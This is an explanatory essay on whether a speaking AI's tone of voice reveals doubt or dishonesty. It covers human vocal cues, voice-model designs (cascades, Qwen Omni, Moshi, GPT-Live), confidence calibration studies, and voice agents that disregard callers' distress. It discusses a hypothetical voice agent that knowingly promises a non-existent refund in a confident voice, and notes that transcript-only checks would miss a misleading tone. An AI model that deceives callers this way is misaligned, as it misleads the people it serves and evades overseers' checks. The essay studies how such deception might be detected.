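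Even so, listeners' ratings of the witnesses' confidence hardly matched the witnesses' own. The correlation was .19 for the Swedes, .04 for the Americans and .01 for the Indians. Phrases such as "I think" may have helped the Swedes, despite the instruction to ignore the words. Differences between speakers may also have hidden much of the pattern, since a timid witness can be sure of something and still say it quietly.

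### How doubt comes to sound like dishonesty

To find out what makes a voice sound certain or honest, Goupil and colleagues started with recordings of a man and a woman saying ten made-up French words. Software flattened the pitch and evened out the loudness and length of each word, then varied all three at random from moment to moment, within the range of natural speech.

Twenty French listeners heard 880 pairs of these recordings in each of two sessions, a week apart. Both recordings in a pair were of the same speaker saying the same word, so only the tone differed. In one session, listeners chose the recording in which the speaker sounded more certain, and in the other, the one in which the speaker sounded more as if they were lying. Goupil and colleagues then compared the average sound of the chosen recordings with that of the rejected ones. If the words a listener picks as certain end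 at a lower pitch than the words she rejects, a low ending is part of what certainty sounds like to her. With this method, called reverse correlation, researchers don't have to guess in advance which features matter.

Voices seemed both more certain and more honest when the pitch fell, the beginning of the word was louder, the speech was faster, and the pitch and speed varied less. Average pitch had no reliable effect on either judgement. Listeners gave matching answers about the same pair in the certainty and honesty sessions 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. When the same pair came up twice within a session, they repeated their own choice only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty, so a 61% match means the two judgements overlap heavily, though not completely.

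The shared pattern may come from the way speech works. When people talk without strain, their pitch and loudness tend to start higher and drop over an utterance as the air pressure below the vocal folds falls. Mental effort disturbs this pattern and makes speech slower and less even. Goupil and colleagues argue that listeners interpret signs of effort as doubt or dishonesty, depending on the question. They compare these signs to shivering, which happens naturally in the cold but which people can also do on purpose to show that they are cold.

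If the vocal pattern comes from the body rather than convention, people should recognise it in languages they don't speak. Goupil and colleagues applied the pattern to recordings of French-sounding words and played them to 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers with no exposure to French. Both groups rated certainty as French listeners did. A mixed group of 12 people, whose languages included Japanese, Mandarin and Marathi, gave similar ratings. However, these groups judged only certainty, so the results do not show that people everywhere also hear doubt as dishonesty.

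Listeners reacted to the pattern even when it had nothing to do with their task. Forty people, who had not been told that tone was of interest, heard lists of six made-up words and then picked which of three words on a screen had been in the list. They recognised words spoken in a doubtful or dishonest tone slightly better, with a d′ of 1.80 against 1.68. Goupil and colleagues suggest that such a tone attracts attention because most speech sounds effortless. They also see a drawback, since remembering unreliable information especially well would not help people over a longer period.

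People could not describe what they were listening for. When asked, they agreed that speakers who are certain talk louder and at a lower pitch and that liars have higher voices, but they did not agree about speed or about whether pitch rises or falls. Yet the rise or fall in pitch had influenced listeners' choices and average pitch had not.

### Whether suspicion of doubt protects listeners

Suppose a manager asks two employees whether they locked the office. One vaguely remembers locking it and says "yes" with a rising pitch. The other knows she left it unlocked but says "yes" in a firm voice. A manager who relies on tone will suspect the honest employee and believe the liar.

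Goupil and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that people have dedicated mechanisms for detecting unreliable speakers efficiently, which counts against the view that humans are highly gullible. Their experiments show that listeners respond quickly and consistently to a particular sound. But none of the recordings contained a lie. The words had no meaning and software had set the tone, so no answer about honesty could be right or wrong. Judgements of honesty that were "above chance" therefore matched the sound of the voice, not the truth.

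Sounding unsure is weak evidence of lying, because liars sound unsure only slightly more often than honest people do. Suppose that 90 of an insurer's 100 callers are honest and ten are lying, and that a fifth of each group sounds unsure. A clerk who suspects every caller who sounds unsure will suspect 18 honest people and two liars, and will believe the other eight liars.

Distrusting people who sound unsure is more useful against honest mistakes than against lies. They are somewhat more likely to be wrong, so it can be sensible to check what they say. A listener who only needs to decide whether to rely on a claim loses little by confusing doubt with dishonesty, because both are reasons for caution. The confusion does more harm when the listener has to judge the speaker, as a police officer or an employer might, or when the speaker is lying and sounds sure.

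### Sounding sure on purpose

People can at least partly control their pitch, loudness and speed. Goupil and Aucouturier cite Van Zant and Berger's (2020) work on speakers trying to persuade as evidence that people deliberately use the vocal features that accompany real confidence. Goupil and colleagues acknowledge that deceivers can do this too, and that a lie therefore need not come with any particular tone of voice.

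Listeners may discount a confident tone if they have a reason to think it is put on. Goupil and colleagues tested this with two further groups of 20 French listeners, who heard recordings with either the certain and honest pattern or the doubtful and dishonest one. One group believed the speakers were answering questions of varying difficulty, and rated how certain they sounded. Seventeen of the 20 heard the certain and honest pattern as more certain, and nobody heard the reverse.

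The other group believed that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, and rated whether they were lying. Eight of these listeners took a doubtful tone as a sign of lying, seven took a confident tone as the sign, and five made no clear distinction between the two. Both groups heard the same recordings, but suspecting a bluff made these listeners disagree about what the tone meant. Some apparently reasoned that a bluffer would try to sound confident, and others that the attempt would fail.

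It is less clear which parts of a confident voice a person can fake. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that average pitch may be easier to change on purpose than the rise and fall within a word, and they leave open whether speakers who want to persuade can control the whole pattern. If the final fall in pitch is hard to produce without feeling sure, it would be a more trustworthy sign of certainty than volume, but only when a person speaks unaided. In experiments by Goupil and colleagues, software added the complete pattern to the voices of speakers who had no opinion to be sure of, and only three of the 115 participants remarked without prompting that the voices sounded unnatural.

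## How a speaking AI gets its tone of voice

A person thinks and speaks with one body, so doubt can change her voice even if she doesn't want it to. In an AI system, doubt can change the voice only if the part that works out the answer passes some trace of that doubt to the part that makes the sound. Developers connect these parts in three main ways. Each can be illustrated with the version of the airline call where the voice agent has the current policy but still answers, "Yes, you get a full refund until Friday."

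### A language model and a program that reads aloud

In a cascade, a language model writes text and a separate program reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. One model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote a reply and a third turned the reply into audio.

When the caller asks about her refund, the first model transcribes "Can I get my money back?" without recording her worried tone. The language model reads those words together with its instructions and computes its hidden states, the internal activations that a probe can read. It uses these to give every possible next word a probability, picks "Yes", and repeats until the sentence is complete. The speech program receives the sentence and chooses the length, pitch and loudness of each sound. It never receives the hidden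 states or the probabilities, so it gets the same "Yes" whether the language model gave that word a probability of 51% or 99%.

A cascade can sound expressive because the text can include style tags. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) used a cascade to play telephone callers. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 wrote the callers' lines and marked how to say them, and a speech program from ElevenLabs spoke them. All five people who listened to the callers' opening lines heard the intended distress, fear or sarcasm. But the tone came from a tag, and a language model can tag a guess "confident" as easily as "hesitant".

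### A Thinker and a Talker

Alibaba's Qwen Omni models have a part that writes text, the Thinker, and a smaller part that produces speech, the Talker. In the first version, described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker receives each word the Thinker picks and the Thinker's hidden states. According to the report, the Talker needs the hidden states because it starts speaking before the Thinker has finished the sentence. It has to anticipate the tone of words the Thinker hasn't picked yet, and the hidden states contain hints of what is coming. The Talker still needs the words themselves, because two words with similar meanings can have similar hidden states but sound nothing alike.

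In this design, the Talker receives "Yes" along with hidden states that may reflect how close the Thinker came to picking "No". If "No" was a close second, that could affect how the Talker says "Yes".

The next version removed most of this connection. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the Talker "no longer consumes" the Thinker's internal representations of text. It receives the words of the conversation and the Thinker's representations of any audio and images. This lets a safety filter or another program change the text before the Talker speaks it. The Qwen Team also argues that words and their internal representations are "effectively information-equivalent".

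That may be true of what the words mean, but not of how the model chose them. The model's hidden states differ depending on whether "Yes" barely beat "No" or won easily, even though the word is the same. The new design leaves out this information, which a listener would need to hear doubt in the voice.

Some of the connection may remain, because the Thinker processes the caller's audio after reading its instructions, and its representation of the audio could carry traces of the refund policy to the Talker. The Qwen Team included these representations for other reasons, such as keeping a speaker's tone when translating speech. The current version keeps the same inputs, according to the main text of the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). However, a diagram caption in that report still describes the Talker as receiving "high-level representations" directly from the Thinker,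 so it isn't entirely clear what reaches the Talker.

### A model that generates its own speech

Moshi, a model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, produces text and sound together. It divides sound into frames of 80 milliseconds and represents each frame with eight audio tokens, which are numbers that a decoder can turn back into sound. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), at each step a large network takes in the user's audio and Moshi's own audio and text, and predicts the next piece of text. A smaller network then uses the large network's output to predict the eight audio tokens for that frame.

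*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) points out that most of the text tokens are padding, since a word usually lasts for several frames. When Moshi says "Yes", the word and its sound both come from the hidden states of the same network, without a separate program that reads finished sentences aloud.

Moshi's audio tokens can hold much more information than the words alone. Each frame has eight audio tokens, and each token has 2,048 possible values, or 11 bits, so a frame holds 88 bits and a second of speech (12.5 frames) holds 1,100. The words take up at most 60 bits a second, since there are about four text tokens a second and each holds about 15 bits, given a vocabulary of 32,000. Most of the rest describes the sound of the voice, its tone and any background noise, but some of it could reflect the model's internal state.

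Commercial systems have moved in the same direction. GPT-4o processed text, images and audio in a single network, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-Live, which replaced it in ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* says that it passes questions that need deeper reasoning to another model, initially GPT-5.5, and can keep talking while that model works. Outside developers have been able to use the current version, GPT-Live-1.1, since 20 November 2026 and can choose which model does the background work, according to a news report by 凤凰网, *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026).

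The model that decides what to tell the caller about refunds may therefore not be the one she hears. Quartz (2026) describes the background model as a text model. If that model returns its answer as text, the speaking model never receives its hidden states, and the system handles the hardest questions as a cascade would.

### What a voice can add to the text

The difference between these designs can be stated exactly. Let S be the internal state of the model that chose the answer, T the text it passed on, including any style tags, and A the audio. Conditional mutual information measures how much the audio reveals about the state to someone who already has the text:

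I(S; A | T) = H(S | T) − H(S | A, T)

H is uncertainty, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the state that remains after reading the text, and the second is what remains after also hearing the audio. In a cascade, the state can affect the audio only through the text, so the two terms are equal and

I(S; A | T) = 0

An auditor who reads the agent's promise of a refund might put the chance that it is a lie at one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, hearing the recording should multiply those odds by

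P(this audio | this text, lie) ÷ P(this audio | this text, no lie)

In a cascade, the speech program receives the same text in both cases, so the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The program may read a sentence slightly differently each time, but those differences are random and unrelated to lying.

The caller can't see the tags. If the language model tags its unlikely answers "hesitant", she can learn something from the tone that she couldn't learn from the words alone. The auditor, who can read the tags, still learns nothing from the audio.

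Timing can also break the rule. If the language model spends ten seconds reasoning before it answers, the caller hears a ten-second silence that a transcript doesn't show. The equation holds only if T includes the time at which each piece of text arrives. It also assumes a reader who misses nothing, but real people may overlook a phrase such as "as far as I know" on the page and notice it when a voice stresses it.

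| System | What the speech-producing part receives | Can the voice reveal more than the text about the state behind the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Text and any style tags | No |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text and the Thinker's hidden states | Yes |
| Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni | Text and representations of audio and images | Possibly, through the audio and images |
| Moshi | Output of the network that also predicts the text | Yes |
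| GPT-Live, answering with a background model | The background model's result | Not if the result arrives as text |

A "yes" in the table means only that the quantity can be above zero. OpenAI found a clear case of extra information while testing GPT-4o. On rare occasions the model imitated the user's voice, and in one recording it exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. A standard cascade could not do this, because its speech program never receives the user's voice. OpenAI added a classifier that stops the output when the voice isn't an approved one.

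The imitated voice revealed something about the conversation but nothing about whether the model's words were true. To separate the two, let L stand for whether the model represents its claim as false, and K for everything else in its state. Then

I(S; A | T) = I(L; A | T) + I(K; A | T, L)

Only the first term on the right helps anyone detect a lie. A Talker that speaks more gently whenever the caller sounds upset could make the second term large and leave the first at zero. Even if the first term were positive, the difference might be in an acoustic detail that no human listener would notice or associate with lying.

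### Learning to sound like the people in the recordings

Training largely determines whether any information about truth reaches the voice. Speech models learn mostly by predicting what comes next in recordings of people. The Qwen Team trained the current Talker on more than 20 million hours of speech. For GPT-4o, OpenAI created a set of voices with actors and used them in training as examples of ideal output.

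Models copy whatever is in the training data, including its faults. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, adapted the Talker to two new speakers with about 23 minutes of speech from each. Roughly half of the sentences it generated ended in a burst of noise. A widely used piece of software had incorrectly encoded the last 80 milliseconds of the training recordings, and the Talker had learned to reproduce the error.

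Hesitation in the recordings reflects what the recorded people found difficult. Many people would pause before naming the capital of Australia, so a model that imitates them might say "Canberra" doubtfully even if it always gets the answer right. It might also sound fluent about things that people find easy but models get wrong, such as how many times a letter occurs in a word. Recordings of actors are an even less useful guide, because actors sound as sure as the script requires.

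Imitation can still produce a tone that fits the meaning, without anyone specifying the tone. In *PROSODYLM*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) took a language model trained on text and trained it further on 29,900 hours of audiobooks. They converted each sentence into its words followed by a description of how the narrator said them. The description gave each word's duration, loudness, typical pitch, pitch range and rise or fall in pitch, each on a scale of 512 steps. The model learned to predict these descriptions the same way it predicts words.

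Qian and colleagues then gave the model passages about characters whose voices the text did not describe, such as an excited little fox with sharp, sudden movements. Each passage ended with the character speaking one of ten neutral sentences. The model spoke the same sentence about 22 hertz higher when the character's description suggested a high voice than when it suggested a low one. For a conventional speech program without a language model, the difference was less than 1 hertz. The model did less well with loudness, where the conventional program made a bigger distinction.

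The model also stressed the right word in corrections. In one passage, Tom says that Isabella pushed a chair, Jerry asks whether he said "dragged", and Tom answers, "No, I said Isabella pushed the chair forcefully!" Across 40 such passages, pitch was highest on the corrected part and dropped afterwards, as it does when people correct each other. Two models trained on the same audiobooks, but with more common kinds of audio token, showed little of this pattern, while GPT-4o showed it. The ability therefore depends on both how developers represent speech and how much of it a model learns from.

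In these tests, the reason for the tone was always in the text, so anyone who had read about the fox could have predicted the high voice. But the airline's caller can't see the agent's instructions, so she could learn something new from a tone that responded to them. Audiobook narrators also act the lines of characters who lie, so a model that learns from them might pick up a storybook version of a liar's voice and use it when its instructions conflict with its answer. Qian and colleagues did not test for this, and their descriptions of speech leave out voice quality, so the model could not have learned to make a voice tense or breathy.

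### Training and instructions that change the tone

After imitation, developers adjust speech models towards output that people prefer. The Qwen Team asked people to compare outputs and trained the current Talker on their choices with a method called direct preference optimization. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β [ log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂)) ] )

Here y₁ is the preferred output and y₂ is the rejected one. p is the probability the model now gives an output in that conversation, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Training makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting point.

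The formula doesn't include a measure of truth. If the two recordings contain the same words, they are equally true, and people can choose only by how they sound. People who find a smooth reading more pleasant would then choose it over a hesitant one, even when the answer is doubtful. The Qwen Team doesn't report what its annotators listened for, so it is unknown whether this happened. Annotators could also favor hesitant readings of doubtful answers, but they would need to know which answers the model was likely to get wrong.

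Businesses can also specify a tone. Qwen3-Omni has separate instructions for the Thinker's style of answering and the Talker's style of speaking, and Qwen3.5-Omni's instructions for the Talker can include a written description of a voice or a sample to copy. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* advertises custom voices and more control over how agents speak. An airline could ask for a calm, confident voice in every call without changing how the agent decides what to say. If the agent followed that instruction perfectly, its honest and dishonest answers would sound equally confident.

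Developers add some fillers and hesitation on purpose. GPT-Live says "mhmm" and "yeah" to show that it is listening. GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI model for voice agents, can say "let me check that" before it acts, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2, Real-Time Translation and Whisper Audio APIs*. A person who stalls like this may be struggling to remember. When GPT-Live keeps talking while it waits for a background model, the delay may show that the question was hard, but the answer will come from a more capable model. A listener who doubts the answer because of the delay could be wrong about both why the delay happened and how reliable the answer is.

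### Why a machine does not leak like a person

Mental effort, one cause of vocal change in human liars, could in principle have a counterpart in a machine, but these models don't run short of attention in the middle of a sentence. Moshi goes through the same sequence of steps for each 80 milliseconds of sound, whether the words are true or made up. The Qwen Team calculates that Qwen3-Omni needs about 0.47 seconds to generate a second of speech for a single user, so the next sound is normally ready before the listener needs it.

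When a speaking AI pauses mid-sentence, the model has usually generated the silence as part of the speech, because people in its training data paused in similar places. Other pauses come from delays outside the part that produces speech, such as slow reasoning, a search or a bad connection.

A model's hidden states could still affect its tone without any developer intending it, which would be a kind of leakage. But the link would come from training, so it may not resemble the human one. When a model represents a claim as false, it might speak faster, speak more softly, or sound no different. Further training could also remove or reverse the link, whereas a person can't replace the muscles through which fear affects the voice.

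### What voice systems do with a caller's tone

A model can also contain information that has no effect on what it does. Bartelds and colleagues found this when they tested how GPT-Realtime-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and the Plus and Flash versions of Qwen3.5-Omni responded to callers' voices. All four commercial systems take in and produce speech, so the caller's tone is at least available to them.

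Each system played the person handling the call in three situations where the caller's words and voice pointed to different decisions.

| Call | What the caller's words conveyed | How the caller sounded | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency dispatcher calls back after a dropped call | Everything is fine | Crying | Ended the call in 20 of 20 runs |
| A bank checks a transfer of $8,400 | The transfer is authorised | Frightened | Approved it in 19 of 20 runs |
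| A charity looks for volunteers | Sign me up | Sarcastic | Enrolled the caller in 20 of 20 runs |

In control calls, the caller used the same opening words in a calm or sincere voice. The systems made the same decisions in all 60 control calls. Changing the voice therefore changed the outcome in one of 60 calls.

When Bartelds and colleagues played the opening lines to the four systems and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of them answered yes much more often for the emotional versions. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus got every one right. A text model given only the words rarely answered yes. The fourth system, Qwen3.5-Omni Flash, labeled the sincere volunteer sarcastic every time and the sarcastic one only 4 times in 20.

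Instructions helped in some calls. When Bartelds and colleagues told the systems not to approve a transfer on the caller's words alone if the tone suggested pressure, three of the systems passed the frightened caller to other staff in at least four of five runs. Similar instructions had almost no effect on the emergency call. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still hung up in 39 of the 40 runs with added instructions.

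The linguistics blog Language Log summed up the study in the title of a post, *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026). The title describes the systems' decisions well but is too strong as a description of how they work, since a system that had only the text could not have told crying from calm speech. The experiment was small, with five runs per condition. It used synthetic callers and predates OpenAI's release of GPT-Live.

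Bartelds and colleagues measured what the systems decided, not how they sounded. A dispatcher that ended the call on a crying caller may have used a gentler voice than it did with a calm one. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that whatever a model registers will show up in its behaviour. Three systems registered distress but acted as if they hadn't, and a model could similarly represent a refund promise as false but say it in its usual tone.

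Developers who check only transcripts would miss a misleading tone. In its safety tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI scored only the text of the model's spoken answers, except where it had to evaluate the audio, as in its checks for unapproved voices. To find out whether tone is related to truth, researchers have to measure the voice and compare it with the accuracy of the answers.

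## Whether an AI sounds surer when it is more likely to be right

If an airline's voice agent sounded less sure whenever it was likely to be wrong, a caller could use its tone to decide which answers to check. Whether this works depends on three kinds of confidence. Internal confidence is the model's own probability that its answer is right, which researchers estimate from its token probabilities or from how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in words, such as "probably" or "I'm 80% sure". Vocal confidence is how sure the speaker sounds from the voice alone.

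An AI's internal confidence, the confidence of its wording and the confidence in its voice can all differ for a single answer. Asked the same question ten times, an airline's AI agent might promise a refund only six times, yet word the promise as plain fact and speak it in a voice that listeners rate as 85% sure. If the airline stopped giving refunds last month, the promise is false, and even 60% confidence is too high. Researchers have often compared internal and stated confidence with the accuracy of written answers, but they have hardly begun to study vocal confidence.

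### Two scores for confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far expressed confidence is from the share of answers that are right. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

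A perfectly calibrated speaker scores 0.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds surer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Below 0.5, the speaker tends to sound surer when wrong.

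In a hypothetical example, two voice systems answer the same 200 questions and each gets 130 right. System A sounds 85% sure every time, while System B sometimes sounds doubtful.

| System | How sure it sounds | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 200 | 130 (65%) | 0.20 |
| B, when doubtful | 45% | 40 | 16 (40%) | 0.05 |
| B, otherwise | 85% | 160 | 114 (71%) | 0.14 |

System A has an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.50, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. For System B,

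ECE = (40/200 × 0.05) + (160/200 × 0.1375) = 0.12

There are 130 × 70 = 9,100 ways to pair one of B's right answers with one of its wrong answers. The right answer sounds surer in 114 × 24 = 2,736 pairs, and the two sound equally sure in 5,628, so

AUROC = (2,736 + ½ × 5,628) ÷ 9,100 ≈ 0.61

A caller who checks only B's doubtful answers, which are a fifth of all its answers, finds 24 of its 70 mistakes. Checking a random fifth of A's answers would find about 14.

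A system can do well on one score and badly on the other. If A sounded 65% sure every time, its ECE would be 0, but its tone wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If B sounded 85% sure when doubtful and 95% sure otherwise, its ECE would rise to 0.28 but its AUROC would stay at 0.61. Regular callers could learn that B is doubtful when it sounds 85% sure, but a first-time caller would be misled.

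The same difference appears in real models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities a model stated for its forecasts with those a probe read from its internal activations. The two ranked forecasts about equally well (AUROC 0.758 for the stated probabilities and 0.756 for the probe), but the stated probabilities were less well calibrated (expected calibration error 0.093, against 0.044 for the probe). When the model said it was 93% sure, it was right 70% of the time.

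AUROC is also related to d′, the measure of sensitivity used for human lie detection. If confidence forms two bell curves with the same spread, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

People who listened to Swedish eyewitness statements and judged their accuracy had a d′ of 0.19, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.55. A synthetic voice would be a better guide to accuracy than those witnesses' voices only if its listeners scored higher.

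### Confidence in words

Left to themselves, language models mostly word their answers as if they were certain. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, including general knowledge, science and mathematics. A separate language model rated how decisively each answer made its claims, from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then collected 20 more answers to each question and used the share that agreed with a claim as the model's internal confidence in it. They scored the match as

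1 − average |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If the airline's agent states flatly that refunds are available (decisiveness 1.0) but only 12 of 20 further answers agree (confidence 0.6), the score is 0.6.

Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to each level of internal confidence when they averaged these scores. A model that always sounded certain would therefore get about 0.5, because it would score high only where it was internally confident. The 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without instructions to express uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set of questions. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved the match between expressed and internal confidence by up to 61%.

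One prompt is especially relevant to speech because it allowed models to use filler words to signal doubt. When Liu and colleagues added it to a basic instruction to express uncertainty, the average match improved in all five models they tried it on, by 0.02 to 0.08. Models can therefore place a written "um" somewhat more appropriately when told to, but this doesn't show that an "um" in a generated voice has anything to do with doubt.

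A model whose words match its internal confidence can still mislead people if that confidence is wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) instead compared models' wording with whether their answers were correct. They asked people to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They used it to score how confident models' answers sounded on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

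| Model | AUROC of ordinary wording | AUROC when told to hedge if unsure | AUROC of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's confidence percentages indicated which answers were right, but its ordinary wording did not. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its percentages were useless. So a model may express information about its own accuracy in one form but not another, and its tone of voice may not convey that information. These figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of the success comes from models saying that they didn't know.

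Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four measures of confidence in 23 versions of open models, using questions in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that models gave to the answer letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. Calibration was therefore worse when models expressed their uncertainty in a form users could read. The answer-letter probabilities also became less well calibrated when models had to express confidence along with their answers, with expected calibration error rising from 0.11 to 0.28.

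The order changed when models had to answer in their own words. Hedges then did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54 for the average probability of the answer's tokens, though both scores are very poor. Terranova and colleagues explain that token probabilities in free text reflect how fluent the wording is. Spoken answers are usually free-form too, so the measure that works best in multiple-choice tests may be a bad choice for setting how sure a voice sounds.

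A model could use hedges in its own consistent way, like a friend who says "maybe" whenever she is 90% sure, and people could learn what it means by them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence when using it. Different hedges had similar averages, and a hedge's average shifted from one task to another. The ranking of hedges seemed fairly stable across tasks, largely because it included answers with no hedge. Excluding those answers lowered the rank correlation between tasks from 0.88 to 0.27 for one model, Qwen3-32B.

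An AI voice could also signal doubt in its own way, such as by speaking faster. Listeners could learn that signal only if it meant the same thing for medical questions as for train times, and the models' hedges were not consistent in that way.

In some models, strongly worded answers are more likely to be right. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it worded answers strongly, although 15% of those answers were wrong. The Llama models they tested were about equally accurate however they worded their answers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found an even wider range among five commercial models: in some settings strong and weak wording matched correctness perfectly, and in others the relation was reversed.

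### Uncertainty inside speech models

A voice can reflect doubt only if the system has a usable measure of it. In *Walking Through Uncertainty*, Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026) tested five such measures in three models that answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Two of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states.

The simplest measure is predictive entropy, which is high when the model gives low probability to the answers it generates. Its weakness is that it treats different wordings as different answers. If a model is torn between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", it is unsure only about how to put it. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning before measuring the spread:

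H = −Σ p(meaning) × log p(meaning)

Using natural logarithms, H is 0 if all ten sampled answers mean Canberra, 0.50 if eight mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between the two. For multiple-choice questions, Kuan and colleagues also used a version based on how often the model picks each option. Another measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the recording supports its answer.

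On a general audio-understanding test with the larger Qwen model, counting options gave an AUROC of 0.85, semantic entropy 0.84, P(True) 0.82 and predictive entropy 0.64. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about which of its answers were right, and the best measures recovered it by comparing meanings or asking the model to check itself.

The measures were less reliable on questions designed to induce errors. When some questions had no answer in the recording, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.79 in the larger Qwen model but 0.52 in the smaller one. In a third model, Audio Flamingo 3, its AUROC was 0.44 on a test of whether models report sounds that are not there, which means wrong answers were somewhat more likely to score higher than right ones. A developer would have to test a measure on the specific model and type of question before using it to adjust how sure a voice sounds.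 Kuan and colleagues scored only the content of the answers, not how they sounded.

### Doubt about pronunciation

Speech generators also have token probabilities, but uncertainty in these does not necessarily reflect doubt about what is being said. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, measured this uncertainty in CosyVoice 2, which turns finished text into speech. They had it read 200 difficult sentences and averaged the entropy of the audio tokens in each one. They then transcribed the audio with speech recognition and counted the characters that differed from the original text. Sentences with higher entropy tended to have more errors, with a correlation of 0.64.

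The errors were mispronunciations, missing words and unnatural repetitions. CosyVoice 2 might be very uncertain how to pronounce "Llanfairpwllgwyngyll" in a true sentence, but read the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" with little uncertainty. It receives the text but no information about why the language model chose it.

In a model that generates text and audio together, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

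H(text, audio) = H(text) + H(audio | text)

The last term is the uncertainty about how the words will sound once the model has chosen them. It can be large just because there are many good ways to say the word "yes" aloud. H(text) includes uncertainty about the answer, but it also includes uncertainty about wording, which is why semantic entropy does better than predictive entropy.

Training can also reduce a speech generator's uncertainty about sound without making any answer more accurate. The same researchers trained CosyVoice 2 to favor audio to which it already assigned high probability. This lowered its uncertainty by up to 58% and, in some tests, more than halved its errors in reading difficult text. A more certain generator reads both true and false sentences more reliably.

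### The same model can be worse when it speaks

A confidence measure that works for written answers may be too high for spoken ones. In *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave two open models the same spoken mathematics questions and had them answer either in text alone or in text and speech together. Both models alternate between text and audio tokens when they speak, so they predict the next words partly from the audio they have just generated.

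| Model | Right when answering in text only | Text right when also speaking | Right in the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 75.3% | 32.5% | 28.7% |
| Baichuan-Audio-Instruct | 66.3% | 53.9% | 50.1% |

Most of the loss in accuracy appeared in the text that the models produced while speaking, and a little more occurred between that text and the audio. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap between only writing and also speaking. On 1,000 recorded questions, asking Step-Audio-2-mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 56.8% to 58.6% when it only wrote, but lowered the accuracy of its text from 48.6% to 39.6% when it also spoke.

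If a developer gave Step-Audio-2-mini a voice that sounded 75% sure because it was right that often in writing, its spoken answers to the mathematics questions would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.47. This means the voice would sound about 47 percentage points surer than its accuracy justified. Additional training by Tan and colleagues raised the accuracy of the transcript to 58.9%, but the spoken answers were right only 36.2% of the time, so anyone who checked only the transcript would overestimate how often callers heard a correct answer.

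These are small models, and the best commercial systems no longer have such trouble with spoken reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* introduced a spoken reasoning test and reported a "speech reasoning gap" for GPT-4o, which scored 92% on the written version. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that four newer speech systems score between 96.6% and 97.6% on the spoken questions.

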